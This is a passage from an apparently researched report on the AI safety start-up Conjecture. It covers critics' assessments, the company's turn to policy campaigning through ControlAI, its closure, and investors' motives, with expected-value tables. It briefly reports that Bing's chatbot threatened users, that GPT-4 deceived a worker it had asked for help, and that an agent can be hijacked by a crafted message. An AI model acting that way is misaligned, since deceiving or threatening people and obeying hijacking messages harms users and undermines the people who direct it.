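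Conjecture conceded that its research output had been weak, and wrote that it had already said so publicly. But it thought Omega should have asked about its current direction, and suggested rewriting the post as a set of questions and answers. It also offered to debate anyone publicly and to help create a questionnaire about safety plans for every AI organization to answer.

Their main argument was that the danger came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which they believed were building superintelligence because they had always wanted to, and not because "the market and investors are demanding it". They argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race should therefore push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it. Omega, however, was recommending jobs on those companies' alignment teams over jobs at Conjecture. They also pointed out that no leader of the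 three companies had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

As evidence, Conjecture's leaders cited a document that Anthropic had used to raise money. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. The document supports their claim about what Anthropic wanted to do, but it is odd evidence for the view that investors are not the problem. Anthropic needed investors' money to carry out the plan, and evidently expected the prospect of an unbeatable lead to attract it. Their argument was also not an answer to Omega's question about what Conjecture would do when its own money ran low.

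Omega denied that most of the post came from the Slack channel and said that the allegation about investors had come from elsewhere. It identified two passages that Conjecture might have had in mind. It removed the one about the company's original research priorities and cut the figures from the one about its planned growth. Omega also made the tone more neutral and gave Leahy credit for admitting past mistakes and for drawing public attention to AI risk. The published post was therefore milder than the version Conjecture had answered.

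Much of the published post relies on public sources, such as Conjecture's own retrospective, so the claim that "most of the content" was confidential looks exaggerated for that version. But Conjecture had some reason for its suspicion, because Omega evidently had some private information about the company's growth plans.

Omega turned down a public debate for lack of time. It agreed that the large labs were dangerous, and called OpenAI extremely harmful, but said this did not remove its concerns about Conjecture. It encouraged Conjecture to publish the Slack discussions, which the company had said it was willing to do if the other participants agreed. There is no sign that the discussions were published.

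### Can outsiders assume that investors want profit?

In the comments, Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the safety organization Apollo Research, asked how Omega knew that Conjecture's investors did not care about alignment, and whether it had talked to any of them. He had not talked to them himself, but he had asked current and former staff, and he understood that Conjecture had managed to choose investors who took catastrophic risks fairly seriously. Hobbhahn said he had no stake in defending the company. Some of his information may have come from colleagues, since Apollo's founding team included at least one person from Conjecture.

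Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought it was extremely reasonable to start by assuming that venture capitalists want profit. Omega had also cited a source who supported its view. If Conjecture's staff remembered things differently, someone was probably wrong, but Shah saw no strong reason to think it was Omega.

Hobbhahn replied that investors obviously want to make money, but that angel investors often also have ideological reasons. To the best of his knowledge, all of Conjecture's investors knew what they were getting into. He knew of some whom Omega had not named, but was unsure whether he could identify them. He said he could not tell who was right, because his sources and Omega's contradicted each other, and he was surprised at how confident Omega sounded.

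Shah answered that both Hobbhahn's and Omega's positions seemed reasonable. Omega said that it remained confident in its sources but that Conjecture might have been more open with some investors than with others, and the discussion ended there.

The list of known backers slightly favors Hobbhahn's side. Everyone the founders named in 2022 appears to have been an angel investor, and venture capital norms are a poor guide to how people invest their own money. But Omega's argument was mostly about future rounds. Conjecture was thought to have raised about $10 million by then, which was little for an AI company, though a lot for individuals to provide. Later rounds would probably have depended more on firms that had to earn a return for their clients.

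Shah did persuade Hobbhahn that negative recommendations should not need more evidence than positive ones. Hobbhahn had argued that advising people publicly not to work somewhere required very strong evidence. Shah replied that every organization already has an incentive to praise itself and will correct unfair criticism, while hardly anyone corrects unfair praise. Hobbhahn now thought Omega's advice was appropriate but badly worded. Omega stopped advising outright against working at Conjecture and said instead that it would generally recommend most other AI safety organizations first.

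It is hard to say whether Conjecture lost any staff or money because of the post. In a later EA Forum exchange, included in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, someone guessed that Omega's series had changed who applied to the organizations it criticized. A user called calebp replied that he liked the posts but suspected readers had "overupdated" on them somewhat, changing their minds more than the evidence justified.

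### How the predictions turned out

Omega did not attach dates or probabilities to most of its predictions, so scoring them takes some judgment.

| What Omega expected in June 2023 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conjecture would need a path to profit to raise more money. | Unclear. It may have raised more in 2023 without one. |
| Verbalize, its transcription service, faced too many competitors to be an easy success. | Apparently right. Within a year the company was concentrating on business customers. |
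| The company would very likely want to make major changes of direction within a few years. | Right. It turned to tools for developers, and its leaders turned to policy. |
| If its products stalled, it would probably train larger models and add to the race. | Apparently wrong. |
| Its secrecy rules might not survive commercial pressure. | Unclear. Its 2024 roadmap described new products but still left out the core of its research plan. |

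There is no public evidence that Conjecture ever trained a frontier model, one as powerful as the best available. Its infohazard policy would have allowed it to keep such a model secret, but the company could hardly have afforded to train one. Altman said that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million, several times what Conjecture appears to have raised in its first two years.

Conjecture isn't known to have found a profitable product either. It had some business customers by early 2024, but it appears from its accounts to have still lost money that year. A small company can lose money while a good product is growing, but there is no sign that any of Conjecture's products was growing.

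Conjecture reached roughly the position that Omega had feared, with little money and no successful product, but it did not respond by building larger models. The founders had promised from the start not to build anything more powerful than existing systems, and their voting control let them keep that promise. They may also have had no choice, because investors are usually reluctant to fund a much larger model at a company whose products have failed. Omega had assumed that such a company could still find someone to pay. By mid-2023 Conjecture was also calling for a ban on superintelligence, which would have made it hard to ask the same investors for money to join the race.

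Omega had warned that Conjecture might have to rely on its competitors' models and so provide them with revenue. A milder version of this did come true. By December 2024, customers of Tactics, Conjecture's platform for developers, could choose among models from several other companies.

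## How did Conjecture's leaders turn to policy campaigning, and how did the company end?

Conjecture's leaders began campaigning for limits on AI in the spring of 2023, about a year after they launched the company and well before its money ran low. That October Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture, founded ControlAI, a non-profit that now campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Conjecture kept building software for at least another year. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was winding down and he was joining ControlAI as US director.

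### From podcasts to a summit

Leahy had been warning podcast audiences about AI since 2020, but in early 2023 he started reaching people who had never heard of alignment. In February, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users, he told TIME that companies were putting "a nice little mask" on systems that were still alien underneath. In March he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later Sifted, which covers European start-ups, profiled him under a headline that used an expletive to describe humanity's prospects.

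In May Leahy talked about "god-like AI" on CNN and signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, although none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement was easier for them to sign because it didn't ask them to stop anything. By June, Omega, which worried that Leahy's outreach was alarmist, could link to eight interviews he had given journalists.

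The British government then invited him to speak at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. Less than two weeks before it, he told the *Guardian* that the meeting risked achieving very little. If people built systems more capable than themselves and could not control them, he said, "the future belongs to them, not us". The headline called him a "tech boss". Running Conjecture probably made him more interesting to journalists and ministers than another campaigner would have been.

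### What the campaigners asked for

A few weeks before the summit, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a treaty to create the only laboratory in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Miotti signed the paper as a Conjecture employee. Jason Hausenloy was at a school in Singapore and Claire Dennis was at Princeton.

The ban would limit the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. The paper suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A chip that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 79 years to reach that total, but a thousand such chips would need only a month. GPT-4, which was already on sale, was probably well over the limit. Governments that signed the treaty would make cloud companies refuse larger jobs. Later they would track the specialized chips and block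 their sale to countries that had not signed.

Researchers inside the laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose limits people understood. They would build something more powerful only after proving that their existing models were safe. Member countries would share any benefits, such as new medicines.

The paper acknowledged that governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, because programmers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. It also acknowledged that putting all the research in one place might slow it down. It predicted that governments would join for a share of the benefits and a say in how AI developed, but it did not address whether a moratorium was politically feasible.

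Conjecture had a stake in this proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues offered cognitive emulation (CoEm), the company's own research plan, as an example of a safer design. They conceded that such designs could not compete with ordinary models trained on more computing power. A moratorium would have removed that competition, so a cynic could read the paper as a small company asking governments to ban its rivals' products.

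But the treaty would have restricted Conjecture too. The paper warned that methods for getting the same performance out of smaller models could be dangerous if someone applied them to the largest ones. It therefore proposed that the laboratory vet such research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Conjecture hoped to sell software based on much the same idea.

The concession about competition is also hard to reconcile with Leahy's claim four months later that CoEm was what businesses wanted to buy. Both could be true if some businesses cared more about reliability than raw ability, but they would have been a smaller market than the one OpenAI was pursuing.

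At the end of October, Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) turned the idea into a set of demands for the summit. Miotti now listed both ControlAI and Conjecture as affiliations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits Akash Wasil as co-author of *Taking control*. The paper kept MAGIC and the limit on computing power, and added a lower threshold above which companies would have to show that a system was safe before they built it. It also called for governments to have a "kill switch" for halting AI development in an emergency, and to practice using it.

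Much of the paper argued against responsible scaling policies, a milder idea then on the summit's agenda. Under such a policy, an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to take more precautions if it finds them. Miotti objected that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because development continues until a test shows danger, and the tests might miss it. In nuclear power and other high-risk industries, a company normally has to show that a project is safe before going ahead.

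The paper also set out in advance what would count as success. An adequate summit would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems, and an excellent one would commit governments to specific limits. The governments that met at Bletchley Park signed a declaration recognizing that AI might cause catastrophic harm, but they agreed to no limits on training, so the summit was less than adequate by Miotti's standard.

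Two longer documents followed in late 2024. One was *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with several co-authors, including Tolga Bilge, a policy researcher at ControlAI. *A Narrow Path* proposed that countries first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems. Governments would use that time to build international institutions, and scientists would try to learn how to make powerful AI safely.

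*The Compendium* contains more argument than policy. It explains why its five authors expected the race to AGI to end in catastrophe and asks readers to help stop it. Leahy, Alfour and Chris Scammell wrote it with Miotti and Adam Shimi, who had headed Conjecture's incubator and also became a policy researcher at ControlAI. All five had worked at Conjecture, and by then the company's leadership and the campaign were hard to tell apart.

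### Was ControlAI part of Conjecture?

Legally, the two organizations were separate. ControlAI's *About Us* page describes a British company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, and an American non-profit called a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) may lobby much more freely than a charity, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible. Neither form allows anyone to buy a share of future profits, so Conjecture's investors could not have received shares in ControlAI.

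Sources disagree about whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* page lists him as "Co-Founder & Advisor" from November 2023 and marks this as confirmed with 95% confidence, but that rating comes from an automated check of a single source. ControlAI dates its founding to October. An older version of its team page names Miotti as founder and does not list Leahy among its nine people. In its current biography of Leahy, ControlAI credits him with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture but not ControlAI, which it probably would have included if he had co-founded it. He was more likely an adviser until 2026.

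The overlap in staff is clearer. Miotti belonged to both Conjecture and ControlAI in October 2023, Shimi moved from one to the other, and Alfour later co-wrote ControlAI's plan for spending $50 million a year. There is no public record of Conjecture giving ControlAI money. But if Conjecture was still paying Miotti that autumn, its investors indirectly paid for some of the early campaigning.

### Briefing lawmakers

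Between its founding and mid-2024, ControlAI ran three campaigns in quick succession, including one against deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI). Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only about extinction. In 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explained in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that they still considered deepfakes a real problem but had come to think that a general dislike of AI would lead politicians to half-measures. ControlAI now considers it a failure when its staff spend time on subjects like job losses or autonomous weapons.

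They compared their method to a sales funnel, the sequence of steps by which a company turns strangers into customers. An employee asks a lawmaker for a meeting, explains the risk, and then asks the lawmaker to publicly support a written statement. ControlAI counts the signatures, and then the speeches and articles in which lawmakers it has briefed mention extinction or preventing superintelligence. They wrote that a recent graduate could be given one of these counts and told to "make it go up". ControlAI had recorded 21 such speeches and articles in Britain by the time it published the plan.

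The group began its campaign in Britain, with cold messages to every member of both houses of Parliament. ControlAI (2026) reported that more than 110 lawmakers had signed within about a year, roughly half of those it had briefed. However, lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't. The *Guardian* covered the campaign in December 2025. By August 2026 more than 125 had signed, including a former minister for AI, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page. That is still less than a tenth of Parliament.

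The statement the lawmakers signed is also milder than what ControlAI wants. In it, they warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they don't call for a ban. A lawmaker who favors safety tests and a new regulator could sign it without supporting an international prohibition, so the list of signatories is better evidence of concern than of support for ControlAI's main goal.

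ControlAI says its campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Leahy and Miotti both testified. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. A British supporter submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognize superintelligent AI as a threat and provide for emergency kill switches, an idea Miotti had proposed in 2023. But ControlAI had not yet won a law against superintelligence anywhere.

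ControlAI reached the public partly through online creators, some of them paid. By early 2026 it had worked with them on 14 videos, and their channels had more than 20 million subscribers combined. The creators included the science presenter Hank Green and the animation channel Rational Animations. ControlAI lists an April 2026 *Washington Post* article on AI doom and influencers among its press coverage. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its website to write to their lawmakers, sending over 160,000 messages by January and over 200,000 a few months later.

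In the United States, ControlAI had briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most of those meetings were with staff. In one five-month period, the group met with 18 members in person and with more than 90 congressional offices. Leahy now runs this work from Washington. In a 2026 episode of the Modern CTO podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he said he used to be "a tech guy" but now worked in politics and talked to politicians almost every day.

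The host asked Leahy where ordinary AI ended and superintelligence began. Leahy said nobody knew, and compared the situation to driving toward a cliff in thick fog. ControlAI therefore uses a deliberately broad definition from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Leahy paraphrased as covering autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He wanted Congress to make it a crime to create such a system, and the United States and China to then check on each other. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill did not include a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that does, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, though it is unclear how much ControlAI's briefings contributed to it.

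### Who pays for ControlAI?

Donors fund ControlAI, but their names are not public. In the German Bundestag's lobby register, ControlAI listed donations as its main source of income for February to December 2025. It declared no lobbying spending and no full-time lobbyists for that period, although it had one employee briefing German lawmakers by March 2026. American groups of its type don't have to name their donors publicly.

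ControlAI has said only that its budget is small compared with the scale of the problem. It had fewer than 15 people in 2025. Miotti and colleagues wrote that with $50 million a year they could raise pay slightly, to between $100,000 and $200,000 for public awareness staff and about $350,000 for principal staff. If most of the team earned a little less than the public awareness range in 2025, staff probably cost between $1 million and $3 million a year, and advertising was extra. That would be less than Conjecture lost in 2024.

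In the plan, the group asked donors for gifts of $100,000 or more and said it was not set up to accept smaller ones. With $50 million a year, it would spend around $16 million on advertising, copy its British campaign in the other G7 countries, and hire about 18 people to brief Congress. The authors estimated that this would give them roughly a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, rising to about 30% with $500 million a year.

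They admitted that these probabilities were "mostly gut feeling", and some LessWrong readers objected. One commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence) asked why the larger figure was 30% and not 3% or 0.3%. Another found the objection odd because people on that forum give gut-feeling probabilities all the time. The plan lists six difficulties, such as keeping a good internal culture during rapid growth and making AI one of the ten issues American voters care about most. If these were independent and equally hard, the group would need about a 68% chance of overcoming each one to have a 10% chance overall. That looks optimistic for the last difficulty, which is getting the major powers, including China, to join a ban or deterring those that refuse.

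The plan resembles, in some ways, Leahy's 2022 proposal to make Conjecture able to turn a billion dollars into many small research teams. It also describes a small group with early results, a repeatable method and a shortage of money, and it offers a small chance of an enormous success. But if it worked, the donors would benefit only as much as everyone else.

### How Conjecture closed

Leahy announced the end of the company in an essay on his own website, *Conjecture: A Retrospective*. The public account of the closure comes largely from a one-sentence summary in an online encyclopedia. According to the summary, the project was drawing to a close and Leahy was joining ControlAI, where he had been an adviser. The summary includes no reason for the closure and no information about investors, products, staff or remaining money.

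A lack of money was probably at least part of the reason, since Conjecture was already running short at the end of 2024 and is not known to have found a new investor.

Investors probably lost most of their money. When a solvent British company closes, it pays its creditors first and then divides what is left among its shareholders. Conjecture's net assets at the end of 2024 were £3.96 million, or about $5 million. If investors had put in $20 million to $30 million, as the earlier accounts suggest, they would have recovered between a sixth and a quarter of it even if the company had closed that day and paid them all its net assets. Fifteen months later there was probably less to divide, unless Conjecture had sold its software or done better in 2025 than its 2024 results suggested.

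The phrase "drawing to a close" also leaves Conjecture's legal status unclear. It isn't publicly known whether the company stopped working but stayed on the register, or appointed a liquidator to sell its equipment and dissolve it. Nor is it publicly known where most of its last employees went.

### Did campaigning replace a failed business?

The order of events doesn't neatly fit either of two easy readings of this history. In one, a start-up's products didn't sell and its founder found a new job warning about the technology. In the other, people who had always thought AI would be catastrophic eventually took the most direct way of opposing it.

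| When | Campaigning | The company |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | None mentioned at launch | New investors and no product |
| November 2022 | None known | Leaders report little progress on alignment |
| March 2023 | Leahy signs the pause letter | First product newly on sale |
| October 2023 | Miotti founds ControlAI | £7.66 million in the bank two months later |
| December 2024 | ControlAI is briefing British lawmakers | Launches Tactics, with £2.86 million left |
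| March 2026 | Leahy becomes US director | Closing |

Conjecture's leaders began campaigning before the business failed, which suggests that campaigning was not a substitute for it. Leahy called for a pause when Conjecture's first product had barely gone on sale, and ControlAI began when the company had enough money to last more than a year. Leahy and Alfour were still designing a programming language more than a year later. Someone trying to leave a failing company in 2023 would also have had better-paid options than asking governments to shut down most of the industry's research.

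The second reading explains the subject of the campaign but not its timing. Leahy was already worried in 2021, yet *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* announced a plan to scale research and did not mention lobbying for a ban. In 2022 the founders thought the problem needed more researchers and money, but by 2023 they thought it needed governments to stop the companies making it worse.

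In between, the founders concluded that their first eight months of research had brought almost no meaningful progress on alignment. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within four months of each other, which made AGI look closer and gave politicians a reason to listen. Someone who expects AGI within a few years and has just learned how slowly alignment research goes could reasonably try to gain more time for it. Conjecture's leaders therefore probably turned to politics because of their scientific failure. The commercial failure came later and better explains why Leahy moved to ControlAI full-time in 2026 rather than 2023.

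The retrospective might change this account if it says that the founders lost interest in the product earlier than the roadmap suggests. Campaigning may also have contributed to the commercial failure, since the same few people were running the company, giving interviews and writing *The Compendium*. Business customers might have hesitated to rely on a supplier whose chief executive wanted to outlaw most frontier work in its own industry.

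No investor is known to have publicly objected to the campaigning. Leahy and Alfour wrote in October 2023 that they had discussed pauses and moratoriums with investors and many others. They complained that too many of these people wanted AGI progress to stop but would not say so openly. They didn't say whether those people included their own backers. A backer who disliked the campaign could not outvote the founders, but could quietly decline to invest again.

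One backer, Ian Hogarth, did agree with them in public. In a 2023 essay, he called for an end to the race toward "God-like AI", while he still held shares in both Conjecture and Anthropic. Miotti quoted the essay several times in the paper for the summit, where he introduced Hogarth as the chair of the government's AI taskforce, not as an investor in Conjecture.

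## Why would investors back founders who expect catastrophe?

Two of Conjecture's known backers, Hogarth and Friedman, have publicly explained why they invested in alignment, though Friedman was talking about alignment companies in general. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* named seven of the company's investors, not including Hogarth, but did not explain why any of them invested. Gross, the Collisons and Breitman do not appear to have commented publicly on the investment, so their motives can only be inferred from their other statements and actions.

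### Engineers and friends

The simplest motive is profit. In early 2022 few people outside the large labs had trained a large language model, and Leahy and Black had just helped release the largest open model of its kind. An investor who backed them for that skill would have expected profitable software and treated their views on extinction as an eccentricity. Such an investor would also have backed other language-model start-ups, including ones with no interest in safety.

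Friedman and Gross fit this description well. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, they put out a call for AI products because they thought almost nobody was using the new research to build them. Patrick Collison told this story in spring 2026, when he and his brother John interviewed them on stage for Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. By then Gross had invested in more than 100 start-ups. He thought it was generally a good idea to fund people who feel they don't fit in at big companies and want to try something interesting, which would have included Conjecture's founders.

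Leahy's launch-week answers would have appealed to the same kind of investor. He wrote in adamShimi's question thread that economic opportunities in AI were "falling from the sky like candy", so Conjecture would not have to direct its research toward finding them. He also said that the team's experience at EleutherAI would keep building models from taking too much of its time.

Personal ties are a related motive. Friedman and Breitman both had links to the founders' earlier work, and several of the investors also knew one another. Gross's first start-up was one of Stripe's earliest customers, Friedman was also an early Stripe user, and Gross and Friedman later ran an investment firm together. If such ties mattered, investors would tend to join in groups, after one person they trusted decided to invest. The list fits that pattern, but successful technology investors are so well connected that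 almost any list of them might. Four of the seven people named at launch came from one circle, so they may not have judged Conjecture independently.

### Alignment as a product

In *Why we invested in Conjecture*, Hogarth gave a commercial reason for Plural's investment. He called alignment a major unsolved problem whose solution could help the whole field advance. He reasoned that people would prefer safer models, all else being equal, so alignment would "likely become a key feature of advanced AI systems". A longer version on Plural's website adds that a machine more intelligent than people might not share their preferences, but neither version mentions extinction.

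On this view, misalignment is a defect that customers will pay to avoid. A bank, for example, would pay more for a model that never showed one customer another customer's account. The investor only needs to think that unreliable AI will be hard to sell, not that catastrophe is likely. But the investor also needs the company to own something that competitors can't easily copy. Conjecture's most influential research, on sparse autoencoders, didn't provide this because anyone could use it.

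The market Hogarth expected may have appeared later. Gross told the Stripe audience that in early 2026 safety had started to limit how fast businesses adopted AI, and that there was "a lot of fear suddenly" among people who run large businesses. Friedman said that a stranger could still take over someone's AI agent by sending it a well-crafted message. Conjecture had announced its closure the month before. Hogarth may therefore have correctly predicted what customers would want, but not who would sell it to them. Protecting agents from hijacking is also very different from controlling a superintelligence, so a company could do well in this market without making much progress on the problem that worried Conjecture's founders.

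### Concern about the danger

Some investors may accept a worse return because they want alignment research to happen. These investors would probably back alignment companies that looked commercially weak, and might avoid companies racing to build more powerful systems.

Friedman described a mild form of this concern in the March 2023 podcast episode *Nat Friedman*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, read out a question from a listener who asked why Friedman invested in both AI capabilities and alignment, and who thought doing so made sense only under "a very small set of beliefs". Friedman replied that the two might not be opposed. He thought AI could bring enormous benefits but carried "a small chance of really bad outcomes", and he had wanted, "on the margin", to invest in people working on alignment, though he did not name Conjecture.

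His answer is some evidence against the anonymous critics, who three months later cited him as an example of a backer with little interest in safety. But he did not share the founders' outlook. Earlier in the interview he said that fearful people and hopeful ones were probably both too confident about how fast AI would improve, since each new model cost far more to train and was not proportionally better. He was also puzzled that alignment researchers kept their work private, as Conjecture did by policy. He expected the solution to be technical, something like a piece of code with a page of instructions, and he wanted people to publish it.

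By 2026 Friedman and Gross were both working on AI at Meta. At the Stripe event, Friedman said that the main project at every AI lab was to remove people from the work of improving models. He also said he had told his AI agent to do whatever it took to make him drink more water, and that it watched him through a camera in his house and ordered him to the kitchen. John Collison joked that he had built "the paperclip maximizer", after a thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. All four men evidently knew the argument for catastrophe, or at least its most famous illustration, but nobody on stage discussed extinction. The 2026 discussion is only weak evidence of what they thought in 2022. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, who disclosed a grant of about $10,000 from Gross, called Gross's thoughts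 on AI safety "at best unclear".

Hogarth was much more worried. In April 2023 he warned in a *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, that such a system could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014. He wrote that concerns that had been building for several years turned into "deep fear" at a dinner with AI experts in February 2023. He said he would keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety or built narrowly useful AI, but could no longer invest in companies that added to the race.

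The dinner was about a year after Conjecture launched, so the fear he felt that night can't explain his original investment. But he already had some concern before then. For the 2021 edition of his annual report on AI, he and his co-author had counted the alignment researchers at the main labs and found fewer than 100. His later fear is compatible with his commercial argument for Plural, and a venture capitalist who has to justify an investment to other people would naturally lead with the commercial argument.

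The essay also contains the most direct testimony from any Conjecture backer on what investors reward. Hogarth wrote that he had found it hard to persuade other investors to fund alignment, and that venture capital rewarded racing to build capabilities more than working out how the systems behave. He held shares in Conjecture, which more enthusiasm for alignment would have helped, and the essay mentions his shares in Anthropic but not these. Still, saying that other investors aren't interested would be an odd way to promote a holding. His complaint was about funding for alignment research, so it doesn't show whether investors like to hear alarming statements from companies that are racing.

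Bankman-Fried may have been concerned about the danger too, because he was funding a foundation that made grants for AI safety. It isn't known how he weighed the danger against profit when he invested in Conjecture.

### Why a profit-seeker might not mind

An investor who cares only about money can also back founders who expect catastrophe, even while believing them. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that makes money worthless. Company A has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the stake, an average of 2.5 times. Company B is certain to return 1.5 times the stake. Either return has value only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so the investor multiplies both by 1 − *p*, and A still has the higher expected return unless catastrophe is certain.

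| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Company A, per dollar | Company B, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| 0.1 | $2.25 | $1.35 |
| 0.6 | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| 0.9 | $0.25 | $0.15 |

Company A is worth two-thirds more than company B whatever the value of *p*. An investor who believes *p* is higher will value every investment less by the same proportion, so that belief gives them no reason to prefer one company to another.

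Catastrophe matters even less to an investor who sells the shares before it happens, because they can still spend the money. If *p* is 0.9 but half of that risk falls after the sale, the chance of losing everything before the sale is 0.45, and company A is worth about $1.38 per dollar invested.

Investors value a company using their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, not the founders'. Someone who agreed with Friedman that the chance was small, say 5%, would value company A at almost $2.40 whatever its chief executive predicted. Alfour's investors could therefore back him without sharing his view, given on Clearer Thinking, that AI would most likely ruin everything, although people could do a lot to avoid it.

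The argument fails if the alternative is to spend the money now. A dollar spent today is worth a dollar whatever happens later, so company A is a good investment only if *p* is below 0.6, and company B only if it is below a third. The median estimate among Conjecture's staff for a catastrophe from any use of AI was 80%. At that probability, company A is worth 50 cents per dollar invested, assuming that permanent disempowerment also makes money worthless. By their own estimates, most of the staff would have done better to spend their money than to invest it in either company. This matters less for very rich investors, who already buy everything they want and are mostly choosing between investments.

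It also fails if a company's success is correlated with catastrophe. The table assumes that company A is equally likely to succeed whether or not catastrophe follows. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.5 and that company A builds extremely powerful AI, so that its 5% chance of success consists of a 4% chance of succeeding in a future that ends in catastrophe and a 1% chance of succeeding in one that doesn't. Only that 1% chance gives the investor money they can use. Company A is then worth 50 cents per dollar, and company B, at 75 cents, is the better choice.

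An alignment company might instead succeed mainly in futures that go well. If all of company A's 5% chance of success lies in those futures, it is worth $2.50 at any value of *p*, because no catastrophe happens in the futures where it succeeds. An investor with a high *p* would then have a purely financial reason to prefer alignment companies. However, a method that saves the world may earn its inventor very little, especially if governments or competitors copy it.

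The comparison changes again for an investor who hopes to lower *p*. Someone with a fortune of $1 billion who could reduce *p* by a tenth of a percentage point would gain $1 million on average, so a $1 million investment that did this would break even if the company itself returned nothing. But that is a lot to expect from $1 million. If every million worked equally well, $1 billion would eliminate the risk, and nobody in the field thinks that would be enough. Investors who want to lower *p* are presumably thinking about more than their fortunes. Friedman's combination of investments makes sense on these terms if he thought the danger was small enough that AI was still a good investment, but serious enough to justify spending a little money to reduce it.

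The last exception fits Conjecture best. Founders who expect catastrophe may turn down profitable work. If company A's founders refuse to build anything more powerful than existing models, and this cuts their chance of a fiftyfold return from 5% to 2%, the average return falls to one times the stake. Company B is then the better investment at every value of *p*. Conjecture's founders promised not to build more powerful models, and they also kept research private by default. Leahy said existing models already offered "unlimited potential for products". An investor who believed him could assume the promise would barely reduce returns, while one who didn't would have wanted a lower share price.

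### Do warnings work as advertising?

The most cynical explanation is that alarm attracts money because it makes the technology sound powerful. This claim was already common when Hogarth wrote his essay. He reported the Distributed AI Research Institute's view that companies used the "hype" about God-like AI to attract attention and capital. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that OpenAI had the most to gain if everyone believed its product could transform or destroy the world.

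*The psychology of AI doom*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to "gin up investor interest", on the theory that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. According to an article on the website The State of AI (not Hogarth's annual report), a company that soberly warns about its own product sounds more honest than one that boasts, which might lead investors to believe it. The article adds that since "you cannot end civilization with a feature", the warning also implies enormous scale.

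The warning can make a company more attractive even to an investor who takes it seriously. Suppose it raises the investor's estimate of company A's chance of success from 5% to 6%, and *p* from 0.1 to 0.2. Company A is then worth $2.40 per dollar, up from $2.25. Its value would fall below $2.25 only if the warning raised *p* above 0.25.

Other critics think the intended audience is the public or the government. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses a frightening story in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, which left out how much people had prompted and helped the model. It suggests that a company might publish such a story because it is "the best advertising money can't buy". Hogarth's essay retells what seems to be the same story, about GPT-4 deceiving a worker it had asked for help, so at least one AI investor found it impressive. Kayser-Bril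 (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about distant threats to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms they could regulate now. He contrasts this with the nuclear industry, which always played down its risks. But that contrast can also be used to argue against the advertising explanation, since reactor builders could have publicized their product's dangers too if that were a reliable way to sell it.

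Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" but thinks executives now talk about threats to jobs rather than to civilization. That would be a better pitch to investors because it suggests who the customers are, which a prediction of extinction doesn't. A founder who says AI will replace accountants is also telling investors that companies could buy it to save on salaries.

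A LessWrong post, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …*, gives perhaps the fullest reply to the claim that AI companies warn of danger to create hype. It notes that people were warning about advanced AI before any of the leading labs existed, and that some of the loudest warnings come from academics and from employees who gave up money to speak. If the tactic worked well, all the labs would have adopted it, but several, including Meta, never did. Companies using it would also sound most alarming while raising money, yet one chief executive published a very hopeful essay during a fundraising drive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also suggests taking the warnings at face value, because the labs work with models the public hasn't seen yet.

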